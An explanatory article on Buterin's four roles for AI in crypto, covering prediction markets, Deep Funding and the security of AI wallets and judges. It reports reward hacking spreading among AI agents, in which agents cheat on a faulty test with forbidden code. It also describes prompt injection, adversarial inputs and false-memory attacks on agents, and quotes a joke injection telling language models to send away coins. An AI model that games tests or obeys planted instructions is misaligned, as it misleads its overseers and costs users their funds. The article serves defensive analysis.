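# Vitalik Buterin's four roles for AI in crypto: player, interface, rules and objective

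## What are the four roles, and how are they told apart?

In a blog post on 30 January 2024, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, sorted the ways artificial intelligence and blockchains can work together into four roles. The news site ChainCatcher carries the text as *Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications* (2024). An AI can be a player in a game, the interface to the game, the rules of the game or the game's objective. Buterin rated each role and was most favorable about AI as a player and most wary of AI as the rules.

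A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in sync, so no single company can alter it. Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs, including smart contracts, which hold money and move it by fixed rules. A DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) is a group that governs shared funds through smart contracts and votes. Smart contracts cannot access information outside their own blockchain, so they depend on oracles to supply facts such as who won an election. An oracle may be a company's data feed, a vote among token holders, or an AI, and much of Buterin's worry starts with AI oracles.

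The "game" is a mechanism, meaning any set of rules that turns what people or programs do into payments or decisions. Auctions and elections are mechanisms. Buterin credits the metaphor to an essay by the programmer Virgil Griffith, who argued that Ethereum is a game-changing technology in the literal sense.

### Why the answer had been disappointing

People had asked Buterin for years where crypto and AI intersect most fruitfully. The post's opening paragraph, reproduced in the original English in CryptoCraft's *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, says some answers are easy "at a superficial vibe level": crypto is decentralized while AI is centralized, blockchains are transparent while AI is opaque, and AI needs data, which blockchains store. These answers don't describe a product anyone could build, and when people asked for specific applications, Buterin had few to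 offer. Tutova (2023), in *It’s been a year since Ethereum completed its switch*, recorded one such answer for Fortune two months before the post: "the intersection is less than it seems." Buterin did mention combining machine learning with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its hidden inputs, but called it a pretty small area.

According to Buterin's post, the previous three years had changed the situation by bringing large language models, stronger cryptography (including zero-knowledge proofs and methods for computing on data that stays encrypted), and blockchains cheap enough for very small transactions. The low transaction costs matter a good deal for the player role. Still, the two months between the interview and the post are a short time for a change of mind, and the post repeats some of the interview's topics: AIs that use crypto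 tokens, and DAOs that govern the training of an AI. The newer element is that Buterin sorts the topics he had been listing by the position the AI holds in a mechanism.

### The definitions and the ratings

*Intersections of Web3 and AI*, a literature review by Hyland-Wood and Johnson (2024), reproduces Buterin's definitions word for word. An AI is a player when it takes part in a mechanism where "the ultimate source of the incentives comes from a protocol with human inputs". It buys, bids or bets like anyone else, and its earnings ultimately depend on what people put into the protocol. Buterin rates this role "highest viability". The standard example is the arbitrage bot. If a token trades at 100 dollars on one exchange and 101 on another, the bot buys at the lower price, sells at the higher and keeps the difference, less fees. By 2024, bots had done this on decentralized exchanges for nearly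 a decade, and most were far simpler than a language model. Buterin expected a much larger group of AI players to follow, above all AIs that bet in very small prediction markets.

As an interface, the AI stands between a person and the mechanism. It helps users understand what they are looking at and makes sure that what they sign matches what they intend. Buterin rates this role "high potential, but with risks". His examples are wallets, the programs people use to hold and send tokens. One of them, Rabby, simulates a transaction and shows the expected result before the user signs. An AI could also explain in plain language what the application does, or warn that a token is a counterfeit of a better-known one. In 2024 Buterin thought an AI-only interface was too risky and wanted the AI alongside conventional screens.

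Buterin describes AI as part of the rules as "blockchains, DAOs and similar mechanisms directly calling into AIs". The program sends a question to a model and acts on the answer, with no person in between. His example is the "AI judge", and he rates this role "tread very carefully".

In the objective role, people design a mechanism to build and maintain an AI that has uses beyond that mechanism. The mechanism uses crypto either to reward people for better training or to prevent the AI from leaking private data or being misused. The Bittensor network takes the first approach, using crypto incentives to encourage the production of better AI. Buterin calls this role "longer-term but intriguing".

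These ratings measure different things, since viability is about feasibility, "tread very carefully" is about danger, and "longer-term" is about time. Buterin is firmer in the post's conclusion, which The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) quotes. He calls uses that keep the old mechanism and replace its players with AIs "the most immediately promising and the easiest to get right". The hardest are those in which applications would rely on a single decentralized AI that everyone trusts, which he calls a "singleton". The warning covers both the objective and rules roles, because a project whose objective is to build such an AI might produce one that an application could then use as its rules.

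Most of this ranking comes from a conflict over openness. Buterin holds that in cryptography only open source makes a system secure, because outsiders can look for flaws and nobody has to take the builder's word. But an open AI model is easier to attack, because anyone can download it, try inputs in private until one produces the wrong answer, and then use that input where money is at stake. The computer scientist Ari Juels describes the mismatch in the University of Bern's *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO* (2026), a notice of a survey he co-edited. He calls crypto a "hard" technology with rigorous guarantees and AI a "soft" one that nobody fully understands, and says that combining them naively "can be like soldering Jell-O". Players largely avoid the conflict, because each owner can keep a model secret while the rules of the game stay open. A model that serves as the rules cannot avoid it, because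 the people with money in the contract want to inspect the model, and opening it to them also opens it to thieves.

### One dispute, four positions

A quick way to tell the roles apart is to ask what happens to the money if one AI errs or is tricked. Suppose a client has put 1,000 dollars into a smart contract to pay a freelancer for a translation. The freelancer delivers, and the client says the work is bad. Buterin's list of questions for small AI markets includes a similar case, whether work submitted on an online task market is acceptable.

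With AIs as players, the contract opens a small market on whether a human jury would accept the translation. Dozens of AIs read it and stake a few cents each. Either side can appeal by putting up more money, and human jurors decide only after several appeals. (Buterin points to Augur and Kleros, two existing systems with similar rounds.) If one AI accepts a fluent but wrong translation, its owner loses a few cents to the owners of better AIs. The 1,000 dollars goes to the wrong party only if most of the AIs make the same mistake and nobody appeals.

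The AI is the interface if it instead works as the client's assistant. It compares the translation with the original and advises the client to pay or refuse, and the client signs. A dishonest freelancer might hide an instruction to the assistant in the document, and a client who follows the resulting advice pays 1,000 dollars for a bad translation. The contract has still worked as designed, and clients who use other tools or check the translation themselves lose nothing.

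In the rules role, the contract sends the translation to one named model and pays according to the model's answer. A freelancer who finds a passage that fools the model collects the money at once, and no one is in a position to object. The same passage may also work on every other job the platform settles with that model, so the possible loss is all the money those contracts hold.

For the objective role, the platform's users might form a DAO that pays people to contribute old disputes and computing power to train a good arbitrator. If the arbitrator turns out badly, the members have wasted what they spent on training, but the 1,000 dollars stays where it was, because an AI still being built doesn't settle anything yet. Once someone uses the finished arbitrator in a mechanism, it becomes a player, an interface or a set of rules, with the risk that goes with that position. So the objective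 role describes what a mechanism is for, while the other three describe where the AI sits in a mechanism.

### Is there a fifth role?

Hyland-Wood and Johnson think the list is incomplete. They would add "AI as a social disrupter where Web3 can help reduce negative consequences" (Web3 is a loose name for internet services built on blockchains). Their examples are blockchain records of who owns a video, photo or news story, together with software that consults those records automatically, for instance to check facts or confirm an attribution.

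The need is real, but an AI that produces a fake video hardly has a role in a mechanism. It stands outside the game, and the register would work the same way if a person with editing software had made the fake. The test of what happens to the money if the AI errs doesn't apply, because this AI controls no money. A second AI that checks videos against the register would have one of Buterin's roles. It would be an interface if it advised a viewer, and a player if it bet on whether the clip was genuine. Buterin had raised the wider problem in Tutova's interview, saying that the growth of AI made proof of personhood, the task of showing that an account belongs to a human being, much more important to solve. This is effectively the fifth category, but Buterin did not make it a heading two months later. The objection shows that the four roles are not a full map of how crypto and AI affect each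 other, but it does not refute the narrower scheme that Buterin defined.

Hyland-Wood and Johnson also cite a scheme by Mohamed Baioumy and Alex Cheema, which they summarize as three classes: blockchains help AI, AI helps blockchains, or the two exist side by side without interacting. In *AI x Crypto Primer* (2024), however, Baioumy and Cheema do not count mere coexistence as a combination. Their example of coexistence is a companion chatbot app that takes payment in crypto because card companies might object to its content. They divide the other two classes by depth, calling support internal if one technology becomes part of the other's workings and external if it helps from outside.

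This classification sorts by who helps whom, which suits investors, roughly the readers Baioumy and Cheema have in mind. It is less useful for judging risk. Under "AI helping crypto" they list both models that audit smart contracts and AI agents that manage a DAO. If an auditing model makes a mistake, someone else can still catch the bug, but an agent that makes a mistake may spend the DAO's treasury. Their internal/external split does separate the two, but it runs opposite to Buterin's ranking. Baioumy and Cheema expect larger rewards from deep integration, where Buterin advises caution. Both views can be right, since Baioumy and Cheema are estimating the gain if the integration works and Buterin the loss if it doesn't.

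### The revision of February 2026

On 9 February 2026 Buterin returned to the subject in a post on X that opens with a link to the 2024 essay. The post was partly a reply to Anatoly Yakovenko, co-founder of the rival blockchain Solana, whose focus on artificial general intelligence Buterin found too narrow, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Buterin views Ethereum and AGI frameworks as philosophically alike*. ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) gives the fullest account. This time Buterin starts from the future he wants, in which people keep their freedom and power and the world does not blow up, and then names four directions for work on Ethereum that would help. The table matches these directions to the 2024 roles. Buterin did not match them himself, so the pairings are a matter of judgement.

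| Direction (2026) | What Buterin lists under it | Nearest role (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Private and trustless use of AI | Models on the user's own machine; payments to a remote model that do not link one request to the next; proofs about what a server ran | Interface, with cryptography from the objective role |
| An economic layer for AIs | Bots that hire bots; security deposits; in time, dispute resolution on the blockchain; ERC-8004, a standard for the identity and reputation of AI agents | Player |
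| Verifying everything oneself | Using applications without a third party's website; local models that propose and check transactions; audits of smart contracts | Interface |
| Better markets and governance | Prediction and decision markets, new voting systems, complex auctions | Player |

The player role has grown in two ways. Buterin's case for better markets continues from 2024. He argues that many clever mechanisms failed because people have too little attention to take part in them, and that language models remove that limit. The economic layer expands the role further. Under the 2024 definition, the money came ultimately from a protocol with human inputs, and Buterin gave one sentence to the related idea of AIs that pay one another. Two years later, he treats them as a separate direction, and a bot hired by another bot fits the old definition only if its payment can be traced back to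 a person.

The interface role has grown more. The wallet helper of 2024 explained a transaction that a website had prepared. Buterin now wants a model that makes the website unnecessary and also reads the contract's code for the user. The cypherpunks, activists who looked to cryptography for personal freedom, hoped that people could verify everything and trust nobody. That had never been practical because no one can read all that code, but Buterin's idea revives the hope.

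AI as the rules has nearly vanished. No direction on ForkLog's list calls for an AI judge, though dispute resolution on the blockchain could use one. This is weak evidence that Buterin changed his mind, since he was listing things worth building and had warned against this role from the start. The objective role is also gone, but its privacy techniques survive under the first heading, and so does its larger aim, an AI that no single company controls. Buterin now expects to get there through many AIs that trade with one another, whereas in the 2024 post he imagined people jointly building one.

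Buterin has since moved further in the same direction. FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), a Chinese transcript of a talk in Singapore, was published on 8 October 2026. In the talk, Buterin said that about a month earlier he had updated his entry in the Ethereum Name Service, which links readable names to blockchain data, without a conventional interface for the first time. An AI agent on his own machine wrote the script in about five minutes. In 2024 he thought a purely AI interface was too risky, but he now expects it to become normal. Part of his reason is the attack on users of the wallet Safe, which cost about 1.4 billion dollars and exploited the layer between the user and the blockchain rather than the contracts themselves. Removing that layer also removes its weaknesses, though Buterin adds that the agent may misunderstand what it is doing or obey instructions that an attacker has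 planted in its input. He also suggested that within two years there may be no applications in today's sense, only bots that post offers on the blockchain and users' own bots that explain the offers and judge which are worth accepting. A user's bot would then be both interface and player, and its owner would bear the consequences of its mistakes in either role.

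## Why does Buterin think AI works best as a player?

AI players already exist, and the mechanisms they take part in still work. Buterin notes that by 2024, arbitrage bots were exploiting one another as well as slower human traders. An exchange doesn't have to trust these bots or know how they work, and trading continues when one of them fails.

Buterin hopes for the same in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%. Buterin had been excited about these markets since 2014 as a way to inform governance, but they had made little progress. The biggest bettors were often irrational, and people who knew the answer would not spend time and money on a market unless a lot of money was already in it. Cheap AI labor mostly addresses the second problem.

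### A fifty-dollar market

Suppose somebody opens a market on whether a website is a scam and subsidizes it with 50 dollars. Few people would compete for so little, but AIs will work for less than a dollar an hour, so Buterin expects thousands of them to offer a guess. Each earns little on this question, but the same program can enter every other small market, so building a good one could earn millions of dollars. As in the translation example, AIs handle the early rounds of any dispute over the outcome, and humans take part only at the end.

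Buterin doesn't specify how the 50 dollars would reach the forecasters. One standard method is economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, under which an automated dealer always quotes a price. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not Buterin's. A trader who moves the probability from p to q gains b × ln(q/p) if the event happens, and otherwise loses b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price. A yes-or-no market that opens at 50% can cost its sponsor at most b × ln 2, so a maximum subsidy of 50 dollars gives b = 50/ln 2, or about 72.1.

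| Move in the price | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Expected profit if the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | $42.40 | $116.10 | $26.55 |
| 85% to 90% | $4.12 | $29.25 | $0.79 |

A person might make the first correction but not the second, since five minutes of work at $20 an hour costs $1.67. An AI that costs $1 an hour would still make a profit, because the same five minutes would cost about eight cents. This calculation leaves out transaction fees, which would have to be tiny, and the owner's dislike of risking $29 to make 79 cents. An owner who enters thousands of such markets can mostly ignore that risk, provided the AI's errors in different markets are unrelated.

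### Simple rules, complicated players

AIs would take part because their labor is cheap, but Buterin has a separate reason for wanting to keep them out of the rules. He gives it in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, and it relies on "credible neutrality", an idea he had set out in 2020. A mechanism is credibly neutral if people can see for themselves that it doesn't favor anyone. The four tests are that the rules should not name particular people or outcomes, anyone should be able to read the code and check that it ran correctly, the mechanism should be simple, and it should seldom change.

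A language model meets none of the four criteria. Training gives it preferences about particular people and outcomes, and even when its developer publishes the billions of numbers that make up the model, nobody can find all of those preferences by reading the numbers. It is also among the most complex kinds of software. And AI improves so fast that the mechanism's operator would want to replace the model every few months.

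A rule that pays traders for correct forecasts can pass all four tests, because it fits in a short program that names nobody and can stay the same for years. The players may be opaque, biased and soon obsolete, since the rule pays them only for results. Buterin compares this to an ordinary economy, in which fairly dumb rules about property leave the clever work to entrepreneurs. The comparison holds as long as somebody can say what the correct result is, which is easy for an election. When the question is which software project deserves a grant, the mechanism needs another source of answers, which must also be neutral.

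### Paying for answers

In November 2024 Buterin named the general approach "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) reproduces a passage in which the designer must "start from a fact that you want to know" and then build a market to draw it out of the participants. Readers who never bet get the forecast as a public good. Buterin later recommended info finance over letting a single AI hand out funds. Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain company EigenLayer, objected that the question of which public good is best to fund has no correct answer, even in the future, so there is no outcome to settle the market. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports the exchange.

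Buterin already had a mechanism for such questions, which he calls distilled human judgement. A human jury answers a few questions, AIs answer all of them, and the mechanism scores the AIs on the questions the jury answered. To divide credit among thousands of software projects, for instance, a juror compares two of them, A and B, and says how many times more credit B deserves. Each AI submits a weight for every project, which implies a ratio between B and A. The penalty is the squared difference between the natural logarithms of the juror's ratio and the AI's. If the juror says 4 times, an AI whose weights imply 5 times has a penalty of 0.05. An AI whose weights imply 2 times or 8 times has a penalty of 0.48, because the rule treats halving and doubling alike. The submissions that fit the jury best then set the weights for all the projects, including those no juror looked at.

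This only partly answers Kannan. The market can now be settled, but only by a jury's opinion, so an AI is accurate if it predicts jurors well. When jurors disagree, the scoring rule rewards a compromise. If one juror rates a project 4 times as high as another project and a second juror rates the two equally, the answer that scores best is 2 times.

### Can AIs forecast well enough?

In early 2024 this was largely a guess. The forecasting site Metaculus has since run repeated contests between bots and professional human forecasters. In the January to April 2026 round, 173 bots worked on 297 questions, and Metaculus compared the combined forecast of ten leading bots with that of ten professionals on 99 of them. The bots' combined forecast scored -1.25, where zero means parity, with a 95% confidence interval from -4.87 to 2.37. That was up from -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the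 ten professionals still finished above every individual bot, but the combined score matters more for a market because a price combines many forecasts.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AIs with superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), provides similar evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the human group. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the AIs keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

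Market prices are harder to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Each forecaster receives the current price on market questions, yet 442 did worse than that price. None did better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An AI therefore adds little where many people already trade. But Buterin's small markets would have no earlier price to copy, and the alternative to an AI forecast there is often no forecast.

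Trading results are much worse than forecasting results. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on real prediction markets from 12 January to 9 March 2026. On Kalshi, a US exchange, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, they lost 1.1% on average, but they traded there for only the last four weeks and could choose from the whole range of markets. Models that did more research did no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two much larger groups of agents that traded crypto. In one, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded for 21 days, and in the other, most accounts used play money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting price direction.

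A market can work while most of its traders lose, because the losers pay whoever corrects the price. But owners of losing bots eventually stop, and the subsidy then has to attract the other traders the market needs. Zhang and colleagues' models are about a year old, and they competed without a subsidy against established traders. None of these trials tested the 50-dollar market Buterin described, so the main evidence for it is still the forecasting scores.

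### Deep Funding

The closest real test of distilled human judgement is Deep Funding, which divides money among the open-source projects that Ethereum depends on. Buterin put up a prize pool of 200,000 dollars. An earlier contest had shown that models can predict grants quickly. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, 11 models had 36 hours in April 2025 to predict how 1.5 million dollars would be split in a round run by the grants platform Gitcoin. The best model had an error of 0.016, compared with roughly 0.04 for random guessing. But the models were predicting where donors and committees would send money, and past donations were among their most useful inputs, so a low error doesn't show that a model can identify which projects deserve funding.

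Deep Funding's trial run in late 2025, described in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, relied instead on experts, who made about 700 comparisons among 45 code repositories. The winning predictions in a modeling contest with 30 entries determined how the money was divided. Traders also put more than 10,000 dollars into a prediction market on the same judgements. Of ten model builders who received a trading subsidy, five made a profit and three a small loss. The organizers supplied about 44,000 dollars to keep the market liquid and got back 38,000, so the information cost about 6,000 dollars, or some 130 dollars per repository, which is less than three times Buterin's 50.

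The next round put 350,000 dollars at stake across 98 repositories, but when the organizers wrote their update, model builders had placed only 1,500 dollars in trades. The winning model from the trial had already picked most of the new entrants, subject to some manual exclusions, and had set the market's opening weights. If few people trade, those weights largely stand, and one model comes close to deciding who gets paid, which makes AI the rules rather than a player. The subsidy also weakens the scheme, because builders who trade on credit keep their profits but need only return what is left after a loss. Without their own money at risk, they lack the discipline that made AI players attractive.

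The jury can be unreliable too. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 early judgements from 51 jurors. Where exactly two jurors had compared the same pair, they chose the same winner 89% of the time for the varied projects lower down the chain, but only 63% of the time for Ethereum's direct dependencies, which are more alike. Random choices would match 50% of the time. The samples were small, at 28 and 60 pairs. Jurors who thought for longer didn't clearly judge better.

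Allan Niemerg, who built a new voting app for the jurors, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that they also exaggerated. Their median answer was that one project deserved 5 times the credit of the other, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median of 1.8. One juror valued the programming language Solidity at 999 times Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. Combined with the other data, that answer gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding. Only about 20 people answered all of the new app's questions, because busy experts had little reason to.

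To make the work easier, Niemerg's app shows jurors an AI's suggested winner and ratio. Jurors found this useful, and it may well curb wild answers. But the suggestions build on weights by David Gasquez, who won the 2025 grants contest, and the model is instructed to depart from them less than 10% of the time. If jurors rely on the suggestions, the humans who are supposed to check the AIs are partly repeating an AI's answers. Hiding the suggestion until a juror has answered would show how large this effect is.

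### When the players make the same mistake

A crowd of AIs protects a market only if its members make different mistakes. All 3,505 accounts in the crypto trading trial ran the same underlying model, so they were less varied than 3,505 separate traders would be. Metaculus found that the combined forecast was about equally good with anywhere from two to ten of the best bots, then got worse as weaker ones were added. Thousands of AIs may therefore predict less well than a handful of good ones. However, a market has an advantage over Metaculus's simple medians and averages because it gives more influence to traders who have won money.

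Cheating can also spread among AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Working alone in the basic setup, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Rejecting cheats gave only weak protection. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

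A blockchain displays every trade and payout, so it could serve as the same kind of shared record. If a trick fools the early dispute rounds of one small market, every other AI can see that it made money. Vaid's numbers may not apply directly to markets, because all the tasks were programming and the agents were teammates with no money to gain by exposing a cheat, whereas a trader profits by betting against one. Warnings from honest agents did help, cutting cheating in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which is an argument for a market with several kinds of model.

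The bet against a cheat pays only if a human eventually rules against the cheat, or if traders expect that one would. Keeping human rulings rare makes the small market cheap, but it also gives a shared error more time to spread. Buterin's scheme needs enough spot checks to keep the threat of a human ruling believable, and Vaid's results suggest it may need more than one would guess from how AIs behave on their own.

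### Who settles the last dispute?

Polymarket settles disputed outcomes by human vote, using a system called UMA that *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a deposit, and the outcome stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals, which then go to a vote of UMA token holders. The vote takes two to four days, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. The paper proposes putting language models between automatic acceptance and the vote, much as Buterin would have AIs handle the early rounds.

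In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the US and Iran got stuck at that last stage (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). The two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and anonymous token holders had to decide whether the agreement qualified. Nine wallets accounted for about half of all votes in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. Voters are often bettors too. A Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in about one dispute in five, a voter had money on the outcome (summarized in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In July, two traders sued Polymarket over its settlement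 of a market on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*.

The voting rule makes this worse. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, explains that the rule pays voters to agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. The truth is usually the obvious answer to agree on, but if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early, others may follow to avoid a penalty. To make money, an AI player then has to predict which answer the large holder will back, so a market of excellent AIs will converge on the wrong answer faster than a market of poor ones.

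This is a serious problem for Buterin's argument, but part of it comes from UMA's design rather than from human judgement itself. *SoK* favors secret ballots, panels that include only some of the voters, and appeals to new, larger panels, with a higher deposit for each appeal. Kleros, one of the systems Buterin points to, already draws jurors at random. Such measures make capture more expensive, but they cannot settle what "permanent" means. An AI that read the contract more carefully than any voter would face the same gap in its wording.

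### AIs that vote for their owners

In February 2026 Buterin proposed another kind of player, a personal AI that learns from its owner's past actions and votes on the owner's behalf in DAOs. Few DAO members vote, which leaves large token holders in charge. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees that this is a problem but rejects Buterin's solution, because the AI would be interpreting people's values when they could express them directly. BeTrueCore is promoting a rival voting system, which has no working version yet, and it supports its case with contested claims that random-number generators behave oddly during world events.

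Its basic objection still deserves an answer, because a voting AI lacks a protection that a betting AI has. The owner of a betting bot notices bad forecasts because they lose money, but a bot that votes against its owner's wishes loses nothing, and an owner who was too busy to vote is probably too busy to check. If many members use the same model, a bias in that model could also swing a vote that looks like the independent choice of thousands of people. Owners could reduce the risk by voting themselves on a few randomly chosen proposals and comparing their answers with the AI's. This would be a form of distilled human judgement in which the owner is the only juror.

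## What goes wrong when a user or a contract relies on one AI?

A wallet user who relies on one AI assistant, or a contract that relies on one AI judge, can lose everything at stake if the AI is tricked, whereas a tricked AI in a market of many AIs loses a small bet. Buterin's main worry for both the user and the contract is adversarial inputs, which are designed to make an AI model give a wrong answer.

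A model can be very accurate but easy to fool, because its accuracy is usually measured on ordinary inputs, while an attacker can search for an unusual one. Suppose a scam detector catches 99.9% of fraudulent websites, and a scammer with a copy of it keeps altering a site and testing each version. If each version independently has a 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, after 1,000 versions and above 99% after 5,000. The scammer publishes only a version that passed, so the detector doesn't protect anyone who visits it.

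Greater skill doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes training an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won 97% of the time, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because their instructions and the documents they read are both text. An attacker puts an instruction into a document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. A scammer can test such a document on the same wallet assistant the victim uses, and a dishonest claimant can test one on the model that will judge the claim.

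### The assistant in the wallet

Wallets warned users about scams before language models were common, with features such as MetaMask's scam detection and Rabby's transaction simulation. In 2024 Buterin wanted AI to add explanations to such tools, and he had two objections to replacing them with AI. The first was that a purely AI interface "increases the risk of other kinds of errors" (quoted in Blockhead, 2024). With a conventional screen next to the AI, the user has a chance to notice that the explanation doesn't match the transaction. The second was that scammers can also get the assistant in an open-source wallet and refine a fraud until it sets off no warning.

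By February 2026, Buterin wanted a model on the user's own machine to propose transactions and check those that websites prepare, according to the summary in *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*. He still would not trust a language model with millions of dollars. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Human-Verified AI Wallets for Crypto Transactions* reports that, for large sums, the AI would propose a plan, a light client (a program that checks blockchain data without storing all of it) would simulate the result, and the user would review both the action and the expected outcome before confirming. The Ethereum developer Andrey Petrov suggested another check, in which the AI rebuilds the transaction from the user's stated intention and the wallet flags any difference from the original.

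Running the model locally doesn't answer the objection about scammers. It keeps the user's data private and removes the website, which an attacker could have tampered with. But a scammer can download the same model and test frauds on it without anyone seeing, whereas a company that hosts an assistant might notice someone testing thousands of versions of the same fraud. Models that fit on a laptop are also weaker. The one Buterin runs, a version of Qwen3.5, gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometers, when the real distance is 2,768.

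Buterin accepts most of this in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, where he writes that language models may be "vulnerable to attacks specifically optimized against them". The post includes a joke prompt injection that tells any language model reading it to send away all the coins it can reach. He proposes requiring approval from both the human and the model for a risky action, and making it slow or difficult for the human to overrule the model. He would let an AI spend up to 100 dollars a day without asking. He also hopes that many groups will maintain open-source scam detectors built on different principles and values, so that users have a real choice.

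The two approvals help only if the human and the model make different mistakes. If the human misses 10% of scams and the model misses 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.5% get past both. If the human approves whatever the model approves, 5% get through. The simulation matters in Buterin's design because it gives the user something to look at that the AI didn't write.

Simulations are also vulnerable to what Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, calls state drift. A simulation shows what a transaction would do now, but the blockchain executes it slightly later, and in between an attacker may have moved a price or replaced a contract's code. Ghosh compared several defenses in 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. A guard that simulated each transaction and checked the result against a spending policy prevented 57.9% of the harmful ones, but it missed all 50 cases in which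 something changed after the check. A fixed list of permitted contracts and recipients prevented 71.4% of the harmful scenarios.

Ghosh's own guard prevented 93.6% of the attacks and let through 97.5% of the legitimate transactions. It writes the expected result into the transaction as a condition. If the simulation shows a trade will bring in 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), the condition might require at least 0.99, and the transaction fails if less arrives. All nine attacks it missed were slow drains, in which each trade lost an acceptable amount. A spending limit of 5,000 dollars per session kept the worst loss to 4,760 dollars. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the guard may do less well against attacks that other people design. It also doesn't cover permissions that a user signs outside the blockchain.

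An AI reviewer was less dependable in the same tests. Claude Opus 5.5 became more likely to approve an attack that relied on a later change when Ghosh showed it a clean simulation. In 20 further trials with live AI agents, most injections failed, but both models Ghosh used proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a bridge moves tokens between blockchains). The AI reviewer approved that deposit in the scripted version, with or without a simulation. Ghosh's guard blocked it because a fixed rule limited how much value could leave the wallet without something coming back, whatever the stated reason.

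An attack can affect an agent for longer if the agent remembers past conversations. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) reports tests on ElizaOS, a popular framework for building agents that trade crypto and use social media. Injected instructions led agents to make transfers their owners had not authorized. False memories were harder to stop, because an agent could pick one up on one platform and act on it later on another. Warnings in the agent's own instructions did not prevent this.

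### Open or closed?

Buterin's argument against AI as the rules starts from the same weakness. In full, it runs:

1. The AI that a contract relies on is either closed or open.
2. If it is closed, the people with money in the contract can't check how it works, so it is "no better than a centralized application".
3. If it is open, attackers can copy it, search in private for an input that fools it, and then use that input on the real contract.
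4. So a contract that relies on one AI either depends on trust in whoever runs the AI or leaves its money open to attack.

The first premise leaves out some middle cases, such as a hidden model with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Buterin considers these at length, and whether they work is a separate question. For an ordinary model, the two options are the only ones.

The second premise is right about trust, but a centralized service is often good enough. Kalshi's own staff settle its markets, and people trade there anyway. A company that already makes such decisions would lose little by using a closed model to help. The premise matters more for DAOs and smart contracts, because people use them to avoid relying on a company.

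Keeping an AI judge's model secret doesn't stop attacks, so a closed judge is less safe than it looks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of models that grade or compare texts, cites a benchmark of 15 attack methods on 12 models in which even commercially deployed judges remained vulnerable. Changing only the wording of a judge's instructions could shift its resistance by up to 40 percentage points. The operator of a closed judge could therefore weaken it with a routine edit to those instructions, and the people who depend on it couldn't tell.

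The laboratory evidence for the third premise is strong. In one experiment cited in the survey, attackers manipulated judges in 89% to 99% of attempts. In another, which tried four kinds of attack on five models, the success rate reached 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) describes the same kinds of attack and reports that they carried over from one open model to another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. It recommends comparing the verdicts of several models, because filters that look for suspicious commands miss attacks that use misleading content. But at those rates, two open models that had to agree would still accept at least half of the attacks that had fooled one of them.

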